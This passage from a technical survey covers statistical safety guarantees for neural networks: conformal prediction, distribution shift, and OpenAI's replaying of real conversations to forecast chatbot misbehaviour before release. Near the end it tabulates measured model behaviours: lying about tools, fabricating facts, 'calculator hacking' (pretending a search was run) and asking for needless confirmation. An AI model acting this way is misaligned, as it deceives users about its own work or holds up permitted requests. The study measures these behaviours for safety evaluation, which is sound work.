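where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The smallest such ε is the Clopper-Pearson bound from the section on failure-free tests. For a single yes-or-no property, conformal prediction certifies exactly as much as counting failures does. It is more useful when the certifier also wants to know how large s(x) can get, or when the output consists of many numbers.

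### Starting points that avoid a collision

Lin and Bansal applied the formula to controllers. A backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system will reach an unsafe state, such as a collision, within a fixed time, even with the best possible steering. The usual method solves a differential equation on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical beyond about five. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, instead trains a neural network to approximate the solution. It also produces a controller, but the approximation may be wrong in places.

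To check the network's safety ratings, Lin and Bansal draw random states from those the network rates as safe by at least some margin, simulate the controller from each one, and count the collisions. A collision under this controller counts as a failure even if better steering would have avoided it, so the result is conservative.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars and nine state variables, a position and a heading for each car. With 3,684,118 simulations and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 if no simulation ends in a collision. An earlier version of the method required that there be no collisions, which limited the verified set to a volume of 0.56. Allowing some collisions raised the volume to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974%. This makes the bound on the failure probability 26 times higher, although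 Lin and Bansal call the decrease in the safe share small.

They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, with most of the weight on errors in the dangerous direction. This enlarged the set they could verify at a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000:

| System | State variables | Verified volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
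| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Trying many safety margins and keeping the largest set that passes raises the chance of a false certificate, because each attempt adds a chance of error. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, even a million attempts would raise that chance only to one in ten billion. A more important limitation is that the guarantee covers states drawn from a distribution the certifier chose, and real traffic may bring cars into dangerous states more often than that distribution does. The simulations also leave out disturbances such as wind, which Lin and Bansal name as future work.

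Lindemann and colleagues also describe using conformal prediction to monitor a system while it operates. For example, a network predicts a pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and past prediction errors are used to set a margin around that path. If the predicted path stays at least 3 metres from the car and the margin is 1.2 metres, the pedestrian will stay at least 1.8 metres away with probability 1 − α. Errors at successive moments of a walk depend on each other, so each calibration case should be a whole walk, scored by its largest error. The margin then holds for all moments of the walk at once.

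### One scale factor for a whole detector

The largest error can also serve as the score for networks with thousands of outputs. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) verifies YOLO, a widely used family of networks that draw boxes around objects in a picture. It aims to show that small random changes to the picture will not make the network miss an object it had detected. Exact methods are infeasible because even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

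Their program first runs the network on 30,000 randomly changed copies of the picture and records the largest deviation of each output. These deviations set the shape of a box around the original output. The program then runs the network on 5,000 more copies and enlarges the box by the factor needed to contain all of their outputs. This factor is the only unknown at this stage, so the scenario theorem needs few samples. Estimating a separate range for every output would take over 11 million samples for the same guarantee.

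YOLO proposes many overlapping boxes and then deletes duplicates. An optimisation program checks whether every network output in the enlarged region still has a correct box after this deletion. If the program finds a counterexample, a sampling test estimates how close real outputs come to it, and the program removes the part of the region that real outputs almost never reach.

With 37,000 samples in all, the method certifies with 98% confidence that a random change makes the object disappear at most 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested the certificates with a million random changes per picture and found that between 98.6% and 100% of the certified detections were robust, depending on the model and the size of the changes.

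However, the same statement about one object needs far fewer samples. The detector either finds the object in a changed picture or misses it, so a tester can run the complete detector and count the misses. By the formula for failure-free tests, 194 changed pictures without a miss are enough to show, with 98% confidence, that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of changed pictures. The smallest overlap with the true box among those 194 would also be a lower bound on the overlap for a new change, with the same probability and confidence. The larger calculation is worthwhile only if engineers need the output region itself, for instance to check further properties without new samples.

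### Millions of outputs at once

Segmentation networks label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, pavement or pedestrian. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) study how many of these labels stay the same when the picture changes. Their largest example uses street scenes from the CamVid collection, where the network has one output for each of 12 classes at each of 691,200 pixels, or about 8.3 million outputs.

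Certifying each pixel separately would give no useful guarantee here. If each pixel's certificate may fail for 0.1% of changes, the union bound on the chance that at least one fails is 0.001 × 691,200, or about 691, far above 1. Keeping the total at 0.1% would require a miscoverage rate of about 1.4 in a billion for each pixel, which would take about 691 million calibration points.

A single score for the whole picture avoids the union bound. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, which documents the statistical mode of the NNV verification tool, gives the definition. From a separate sample of changed pictures, the program calculates a centre c(j) and a typical spread τ(j) for each output j. The score of a changed picture with outputs y(j) is then

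the largest value of |y(j) − c(j)| / τ(j) over all outputs j.

If a new picture's score is at most R, every output lies within τ(j)R of its centre. One threshold therefore bounds all 8.3 million outputs at once, and the number of pixels has no effect on the coverage. A pixel counts as robust if the lower bound for its original class is above the upper bound for every other class. If these ranges overlap, the pixel's status is unknown.

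The ranges can be very wide, because the output that deviates most sets the scale for all the others. A box also does not capture how outputs move together. If darkening the picture raises the values for "road" and "pavement" by the same amount, their order never changes, but a box allows one to rise while the other falls.

Hashemi and colleagues therefore apply the score to a much smaller quantity, the difference between a new output and a surrogate for it. They collect the outputs for 4,000 changed pictures and form their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of these outputs. For each new output, a linear program finds the point in the hull that minimises the largest difference in any coordinate, and this point serves as the surrogate. All surrogates lie in the hull, so only the difference between surrogate and true output needs a statistical bound. The final set is the hull plus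 a box that covers this difference.

Solving the linear program with millions of coordinates would take too much computation, so the method first reduces the dimension. Principal component analysis finds a few directions that account for most of the variation among the sampled outputs. The method builds the hull in these directions and converts the result back to the original output coordinates. A poor choice of directions or too small a hull makes the differences larger and the box wider, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration measures the whole difference on fresh samples.

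The team's earlier method used a small ReLU network as the surrogate and computed its possible outputs exactly. That worked only when few pixels changed. The hull needs no training and allows changes to the entire picture. Exact verifiers ran out of memory on these networks. The new method gave the following results, with 8,000 calibration samples per picture and at most one of them outside the set:

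| Pictures | Network parameters | Pixels labelled | Coverage | Confidence | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 minutes |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 691,200 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 minutes |

The confidence follows from Lin and Bansal's formula. If a set missed more than 0.1% of changes, the probability of at most one miss in 8,000 samples would be about 0.3%.

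To test how conservative the set is, Hashemi and colleagues applied a million random changes to one CamVid picture, each darkening about 41,000 of its pixels. The outputs left the computed ranges about three times in a million, whereas the guarantee allows 1,000. The total width of the ranges the outputs covered was 53% of the total computed width, so the computed ranges were on average about twice as wide as necessary. That is tight for 8.3 million simultaneous bounds, but the test covered only one picture and one kind of change.

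### Random changes and chosen changes

These certificates apply to the original network, whereas randomized smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier. VeriVITAL explains that the smoothing guarantee would apply to the original network only if σ were zero, which would make the certified radius zero too. With a conformal certificate, an operator can keep the original network and run it once per input.

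In exchange, the conformal guarantee lacks smoothing's protection against the worst case. It covers only a change drawn at random from a distribution the certifier chose. Liu and colleagues describe this dependence on an assumed distribution as a limitation of all such sampling methods.

The difference affects how to read a comparison by Hashemi and colleagues on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. They counted the pixels that each method could not certify within the same Euclidean radius. SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify are smoothing methods for segmentation, and the conformal figures come from the simple box without a surrogate, at 99% coverage:

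| σ for smoothing | Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal method leaves far fewer pixels uncertified, but its task is much easier because the changes it considers are random. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million input values, so a uniformly random change of length 0.82 typically alters each by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a tenth of one grey level. Changes this small would have little effect on almost any network's output, which also explains why the conformal figures barely change as the radius grows almost fivefold. An attacker can instead concentrate the whole change in the few pixels or the one pattern that affects the network most.

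So the table does not show that the unmodified network resists attacks better than a smoothed one. The conformal certificate is suited to random changes, such as sensor noise or gradual darkening, and does not require modifying the network. But it has to be recalculated for each picture, because the calibration samples are changed copies of that picture. Each calculation takes several minutes, so engineers can certify a set of test scenes before release, but not the camera frames from a moving car.

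## When deployment inputs differ from the sampled distribution

A run of tests without failures bounds the failure probability under P, the distribution from which the test inputs were sampled, but an operator needs a bound under Q, the distribution of inputs in deployment. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, because its coverage guarantee relies on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. To extend a guarantee from P to Q, the certifier needs some information about how much the two distributions differ.

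### Carrying a bound from P to Q

Let F be the set of inputs on which the network fails, so that P(F) and Q(F) are its failure probabilities under the two distributions. No event, including failure, can differ in probability between P and Q by more than their total variation distance, written TV, so

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV.

Suppose the certifier has shown that P(F) is at most one in a million, and the distance is 0.01. The bound on Q(F) is then 1.0001%, ten thousand times higher than the bound on P(F). Nearly all of it comes from the distance, so lowering the bound on P(F) to one in a billion would barely change it. The actual failure rate can come close to this bound. If 99% of deployment inputs follow P and the other 1% are copies of a single failing picture, the distance is 0.01 and the network fails about 1% of the time.

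Another bound uses the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an input is under Q than under P. If this ratio never exceeds M, then

Q(F) ≤ M × P(F).

If every input is at most M = 100 times as likely under the deployment distribution Q as under the sampled distribution P, a failure probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. The certifier can compensate by running 100 times as many tests. This bound keeps small probabilities small, but it requires much more knowledge about Q. If deployment includes a kind of input that never occurs under P, such as a road sign introduced after the tests, no finite M is large enough.

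Lindemann and colleagues advise readers of such a guarantee to check whether the input distribution comes from the problem itself or from the verifier. Suppose a verifier draws test inputs uniformly from a box, but deployment inputs are uniform over the lower half of each value's range. With d input values, the probability density of a deployment input is then M = 2^d times as high under the deployment distribution Q as under the test distribution P. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, M is 32, so a bound of one in a million under Q takes about 96 million tests without a failure instead of 3 million. For an image with 3,072 values, M is about 10⁹²⁵. The number of input values doesn't affect how many tests a bound under P requires, but it can greatly affect whether that bound applies in deployment.

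### A small shift in a thousand inputs

Small shifts in the individual values of an input can add up to a large change in the input distribution. Suppose each test input consists of 1,000 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in deployment every mean is 0.1. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions of a single value is only about 0.04. But the mean of the complete input shifts by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.16, so the total variation distance between the complete distributions is 2Φ(3.16/2) − 1, or about 0.89. By averaging the 1,000 values in a single input, someone could tell which distribution it came from about 94% of the time.

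The density ratio has no upper limit here, so there is no M. Its mean square under P is finite, though. It is about 1.01 for one value, and because the ratios of independent values multiply, it is e¹⁰ for 1,000 of them, or about 22,000. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a further bound:

Q(F) ≤ √(mean squared density ratio × P(F)).

For a failure probability of one in a million under P, this gives 15% under Q. What actually happens depends on where the failures are. In each row of this table, the failing inputs form a half-space with a probability of one in a million under P:

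| The network fails when | Failure probability after the shift |
|---|---|
| the average of all values is at least 0.150 | 5.6% |
| the first value is at least 4.75 | 1.6 in a million |
| the first value exceeds the second by at least 6.72 | 1 in a million |
| the average of all values is at most −0.150 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

In the first row, the shift points directly toward the failing inputs. In the third, it raises both values equally, so it is perpendicular to that direction. By the Neyman-Pearson argument behind randomized smoothing, 5.6% is the worst possible result for a set of failing inputs of any shape with the same probability under P.

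Real shifts in the inputs are not in random directions. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of a whole picture, which makes a pedestrian hard to recognise. A shift in a random direction would usually do little harm, because in 1,000 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction.

### Detecting a shift and predicting the damage

Standard tests for distribution shift measure the size of the change but do not account for where the model fails. In the Gaussian example, such a test would give the same result for every row of the table. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern in supply-chain data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained classifiers for eight tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from the next few months, and tested them on later ones. Coverage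 dropped by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

Three standard shift measures flagged all eight tasks, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. An operator therefore can't tell from an alarm alone whether coverage has dropped slightly or collapsed. The measures may still be useful, since a correlation based on eight tasks is very uncertain.

The loss depended more on which inputs a model relied on. Two of the models that lost over 70 points relied mainly on a document number, and the training and test records shared only about 2% of these numbers. Lee therefore proposes measuring how much of a model's behaviour depends on its most important input. This measure correlated strongly with the loss (0.83) for the gradient-boosted decision trees in the main experiment, but only weakly (0.43) for neural networks.

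Prediction sets can also lose coverage with little warning. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. The target coverage was 90%. Actual coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on held-out patients from the same data, but fell to between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

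Only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 63% in the Indian data. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the training data. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient exactly one diagnosis, indicating no uncertainty, and was right for 23.7% of them. This matches the share of patients who had the disease, as it would if the model had labelled everyone ill. Eniolade presents the result as a stress test, not as an estimate of clinical performance.

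### Reweighting the calibration cases

Conformal prediction can correct for the shift if the density ratio is known. Ordinary split conformal prediction sorts the errors from the calibration cases and counts each one equally. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, 2019) instead weight each error by the density ratio of its case. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose error is treated as infinite. If that weight exceeds a share α of the total, the method has to return every possible answer.

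Suppose a doctor has calibrated on 79 younger patients and 20 older ones, from a population that was 80% younger, and will now treat a population that is 80% older. The density ratio is 4 for older patients and 0.25 for younger ones, so the errors of older patients count 16 times as much. The doctor pays for this with a less stable threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

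(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 31 here, although there are 99 patients. For large samples, this is the number of cases divided by the mean squared density ratio. In the Gaussian example, a million calibration cases would be worth about 45.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of cases, and intervals weighted by the true density ratios covered 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they instead estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated density ratio is p/(1 − p) up to a constant, which cancels out. Training the classifier requires deployment inputs but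 not their true answers.

Estimating the ratio is much harder for pictures. When a classifier can separate the sampled inputs from the deployment inputs almost perfectly, the estimated ratio goes to zero or infinity. This happened in about 2% of cases when Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests, even with only five input variables, so they kept the classifier's estimated probability p between 0.01 and 0.99. The problem can be avoided if the shift comes from a few known variables. For example, if only the share of night driving has changed, and night pictures look the same as before, the weight of every night picture is the new share divided by the old one.

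The method also assumes that the distribution of true answers for a given input has not changed. A property function s(x) always meets this condition because it is computed from the input alone. A medical diagnosis may not, because when a disease becomes rarer, a patient with the same test results is less likely to have it. For this case, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version that weights cases by how much the frequency of each label has changed. That version assumes that the distribution of inputs among patients with a given diagnosis has not changed, and the missing inputs in Eniolade's test would have violated this assumption too.

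### Giving recent cases more weight

An operator who can't estimate the density ratio may still know that recent cases are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the operator fix the weights in advance, for example by multiplying a case's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. Let R be the list of all the errors, including the new one, and let Rᵢ be the same list after case i and the new case trade places. They proved that the loss of coverage is at most

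Σ (share of the total weight on case i) × TV(R, Rᵢ).

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and there is no loss, whatever the weights. For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new case. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, weights that shrink by 1% per step limit the loss to two percentage points. With the same weights, the loss after a sudden change is at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases since the change. This bound falls to five percentage points after about 300 cases.

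The bound depends on distances between error distributions, which can be much smaller than distances between input distributions. If the error in the Gaussian example depended on only one of the 1,000 values, the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions would be at most 0.04, compared with 0.89 for the inputs. A fixed threshold that covers 90% of cases under P would then cover at least 86% under Q.

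Barber and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The ordinary method reached 85.2%, and adding weights raised this to 89.0%. When they randomly shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so the change over time caused the shortfall.

These guarantees are of little use for rare failures. If weights shrink by 1% per step, all past cases combined weigh at most 99 times as much as the new one, so the method must return every possible answer whenever α is below 1%, no matter how long the record is. For a miscoverage rate of one in a million, the weights could shrink by at most one millionth per step. To limit the loss of coverage to another one in a million, the distribution could then move by no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ per step. Barber and colleagues point out this weakness of additive bounds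 and derive a multiplicative bound under stronger assumptions about how the data depart from exchangeability.

### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data. Their method uses a working miscoverage rate αₜ for prediction t and updates it as soon as the true answer is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

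Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each success raises it by 0.0005. After 23 misses in a row, a working rate that started at 0.1 falls below zero, and the method then returns every possible answer, so the next set can't miss.

This safety valve gives the guarantee. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

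(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T, which falls to one percentage point after about 18,000 predictions. With a target of one in a million, the limit takes about 200 million predictions to fall to one in a million. In practice the method can react much faster than this limit guarantees. It kept coverage near 90% in forecasts of share-price volatility for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the ordinary method did not.

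The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that returns every possible answer nine times in ten and no answer the tenth time has 90% coverage but tells the user nothing. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore object that average coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. They add up how far coverage, given the past data, departs from the target at each step. Their algorithm checks for signs of drift and updates its calibration set in response. No method can have a much smaller total in the worst case. To get this stronger guarantee, they assume that the data are independent. For arbitrary, unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes average coverage over the stream as the weaker guarantee that remains available.

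On one of Lee's supply-chain tasks, which had 459 possible labels, adaptive conformal inference recovered 71.8 percentage points of coverage, but its prediction sets then contained 74% to 89% of all the labels. The method also needs the true answer after each prediction. For a car predicting where a pedestrian will go, that answer can arrive within seconds, but a hospital may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

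### Guarantees for a family of distributions

A certifier can ask for a guarantee that holds for every deployment distribution Q in a stated family, instead of correcting for one shift. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) defines verification as checking that a property of the network's output holds for all input distributions in a set. The density-ratio bound gives a simple version for conformal prediction. If no case is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in calibration, running the ordinary method at a miscoverage rate of 1% guarantees at most 10% miscoverage in deployment. The prediction sets are larger than necessary if the actual shift is milder.

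Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, apply the idea to simulated robots with learned controllers. They train an ensemble of networks to quantify uncertainty about the system's behaviour, and use Sherlock, an exhaustive neural network verifier, to help choose which inputs to sample next. The resulting performance guarantees hold over a large family of distributions, and the method scales to systems too large for exhaustive analysis.

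A family of input distributions can also represent uncertainty about how inputs depend on each other. Suppose a controller fails only when two sensors read too high at the same time, and each does so 1% of the time. If the sensors are independent, the failure probability is 0.01%, but without that assumption it can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) carry such uncertainty through each layer of a network to obtain lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe. These bounds hold for every input distribution that fits the available information.

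All these guarantees depend on Q belonging to the family, and samples from P can't establish that. A wider family is more likely to include Q but gives a weaker bound. For example, if a network ever fails under P, the family of all distributions within a total variation distance of 0.01 of P includes one under which the network fails about 1% of the time. The certifier needs deployment data to choose a family sensibly, and the next section covers such measurements for chatbots.

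### Fresh data from deployment

A small labelled sample from deployment restores exchangeability, provided new inputs keep following the sample's distribution. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits such a sample in two. One half is used to train an audit model, which predicts when the old classifier will be right, and the other half is used to calibrate. If the old classifier labels a payment honest and the audit model gives that label a 70% chance of being right, the method treats the payment as 70% likely to be honest and 30% likely to be fraudulent.

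The fresh calibration data guarantee coverage on average over deployment inputs, even without the audit model. The audit model helps the method return larger sets where the old classifier is unreliable, so fewer misses fall on difficult cases. This is easier than retraining the classifier when new labels are scarce.

When deployment inputs have no labels, pseudo-calibration uses the classifier's own predictions as if they were the true answers. This makes the errors look too small. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower limit on coverage that falls as the classifier's loss on the original data rises and as the shift grows. They assume that each class is as common as before and that pictures within a class have changed by a limited amount. Their improved version replaces the predicted label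 with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. They tested it on pictures with altered appearance and added noise, with a target of 80%:

| Pictures | Noise strength | Ordinary calibration | Predicted labels | Some random labels | True deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
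| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 56.0% | 26.4% | 86.1% | 79.7% |

Random labels helped in every row, but coverage was still far below the target on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it was above the target, and the sets contained 25 labels on average instead of the 17 needed with true labels. An operator without labels can't tell whether coverage is too low or too high. Calibration with true labels came within half a percentage point of the target in every row, which is a good reason to obtain a few hundred of them when possible.

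### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker who searches for failures can produce the most extreme shift, in which every submitted input fails and Q(F) is 1. The total variation distance is then at least 1 − P(F), and M is at least 1/P(F), so both transfer bounds allow a failure probability of 1, however small P(F) is.

An average failure rate P(F) limits the chance of success for one weak kind of attacker, who draws k inputs from P and submits the most damaging one. By the union bound, this attack succeeds with probability at most k × P(F). If P(F) is one in a million, an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 0.1% chance. But someone who has a copy of the network and tests an input every millisecond can make a million tries in 17 minutes, which gives a 63% chance of success. An attack that follows the network's gradients usually needs far fewer tries.

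Conformal coverage fails in the same way, because an input chosen for its effect on the network isn't exchangeable with the calibration data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of fraud, where criminals keep changing their tactics to escape detection, so the data shift in an almost adversarial way. Adaptive conformal inference would still keep the average miss rate near its target, since its proof makes no assumption about who produces the data. But it doesn't control which cases it misses, so with a 10% miss rate, the misses could include all of the largest frauds.

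A randomized smoothing certificate still holds because it allows for the worst shift within its radius. An attack only moves the centre of the noise, so the calculation is the same as in the first row of the Gaussian table, where the shift is directly toward the failures. The chance of a false certificate remains at most δ, whatever distribution the image came from.

### Why certified accuracy can still fall

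Certified accuracy is an average over test pictures, so it depends on which pictures the test set contains. Suppose it is 70% for pictures taken by day and 20% for pictures taken at night. A test set with 5% night pictures gives 67.5%. Certified accuracy falls to 45% when half of the deployment pictures are taken at night, even if every certificate is correct.

In randomised smoothing, certified radii can shrink when deployment inputs differ from the sampled ones. If the network recognises an object in 99% of the noisy copies of a clear picture but in only 80% of those of a blurred one, the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.16 to 0.42. If the network instead makes the same mistake on most noisy copies of the blurred picture, that picture gets a large radius for the wrong label.

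A certificate for a clear picture usually does not extend to the same scene in poor conditions either. Darkening every value in an ImageNet picture by 1% of the full brightness scale moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 3.88, which is more than 3.81, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1. Dusk changes a picture far more, so the operator has to certify the darker picture separately.

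Computing a radius doesn't require the true label, so an operator can monitor whether radii are shrinking in deployment. Finding pictures with a large radius but the wrong predicted label requires labelled examples from deployment.

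## Measuring the deployment distribution and setting an acceptable failure rate

Software reliability engineers describe the deployment distribution Q with an operational profile, a measured record of which kinds of input a system receives and how often. Testers then draw inputs in the same proportions, so that their bound on the failure probability also applies in deployment.

Suppose a car's camera operates in clear daylight 80% of the time, at night 18% and in fog 2%. The network fails on one picture in a million by day, one in 100,000 at night and one in 1,000 in fog. Its overall failure probability is 22.6 in a million, of which fog contributes 20. If fog actually makes up 4% of use and daylight 78%, the total rises to 42.6 in a million. The estimated deployment distribution therefore has to be most accurate for the conditions in which the network is most likely to fail, which may be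 rare and have few records.

A chatbot's developer can use a random sample from its records of real conversations as the profile, since nobody can list every kind of conversation in which the chatbot might misbehave.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They picked random user messages from conversations with an existing model, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The team used the share of replies showing each misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model was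 released, they ran the same graders on real conversations with it.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

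The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. After release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts.

### How well the forecasts did

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve because certain behaviours are always far more common than others, but predicting how the rates will change is harder.

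OpenAI's usual tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from any model. When smaller changes are included, the results are closer, with the replays correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

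The replays did less well against a simpler rule, which assumes each misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than the rule on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have been evidence of an improvement). They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before a release which rates will change, so this pattern is of limited help.

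These are some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low. The behaviour became three times as common, whereas a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected it to almost disappear. The average result also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. With fabricated facts excluded, the replays would have been slightly more accurate on average than assuming no change.

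### Why the worst forecasts failed

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4's replies to messages from its own deployment. Any systematic difference between those replies and the real ones must come from the simulation, because the model and the kind of messages are the same. To measure the effect of the change in messages, they compared those simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

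The simulation caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools such as web search are hard to simulate because they depend on outside information that keeps changing. But Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in software between the simulation and the live service, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, gives a median simulation error of only 1.2 for disallowed content.

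The small effect of changed messages is encouraging. The transfer bounds in the previous section must allow for the worst shift of a given size, while this comparison measures how a real shift affected the failure rates. But it covers only one step between similar models, and a new tool or a new group of users could change the messages much more.

Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for the median behaviour this variation was larger than the change between models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

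Developers can check a forecast after release only if they don't change how they measure. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates.

### How rare a behaviour can be

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody has written a grader for, the limit is about 1 in 35,000, assuming that an automated audit detects any new kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, then by the union bound, the chance that any kind this common occurs fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

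The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but there is little evidence of how reliably the audit would detect one. OpenAI knows of only one new kind in these releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release, but it was fairly common. An audit might miss a subtler behaviour even if it occurred more than ten times.

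A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To estimate such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which replays more of the conversations likely to cause trouble. Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures that arise only from uses that emerged later.

### When a model recognises a test

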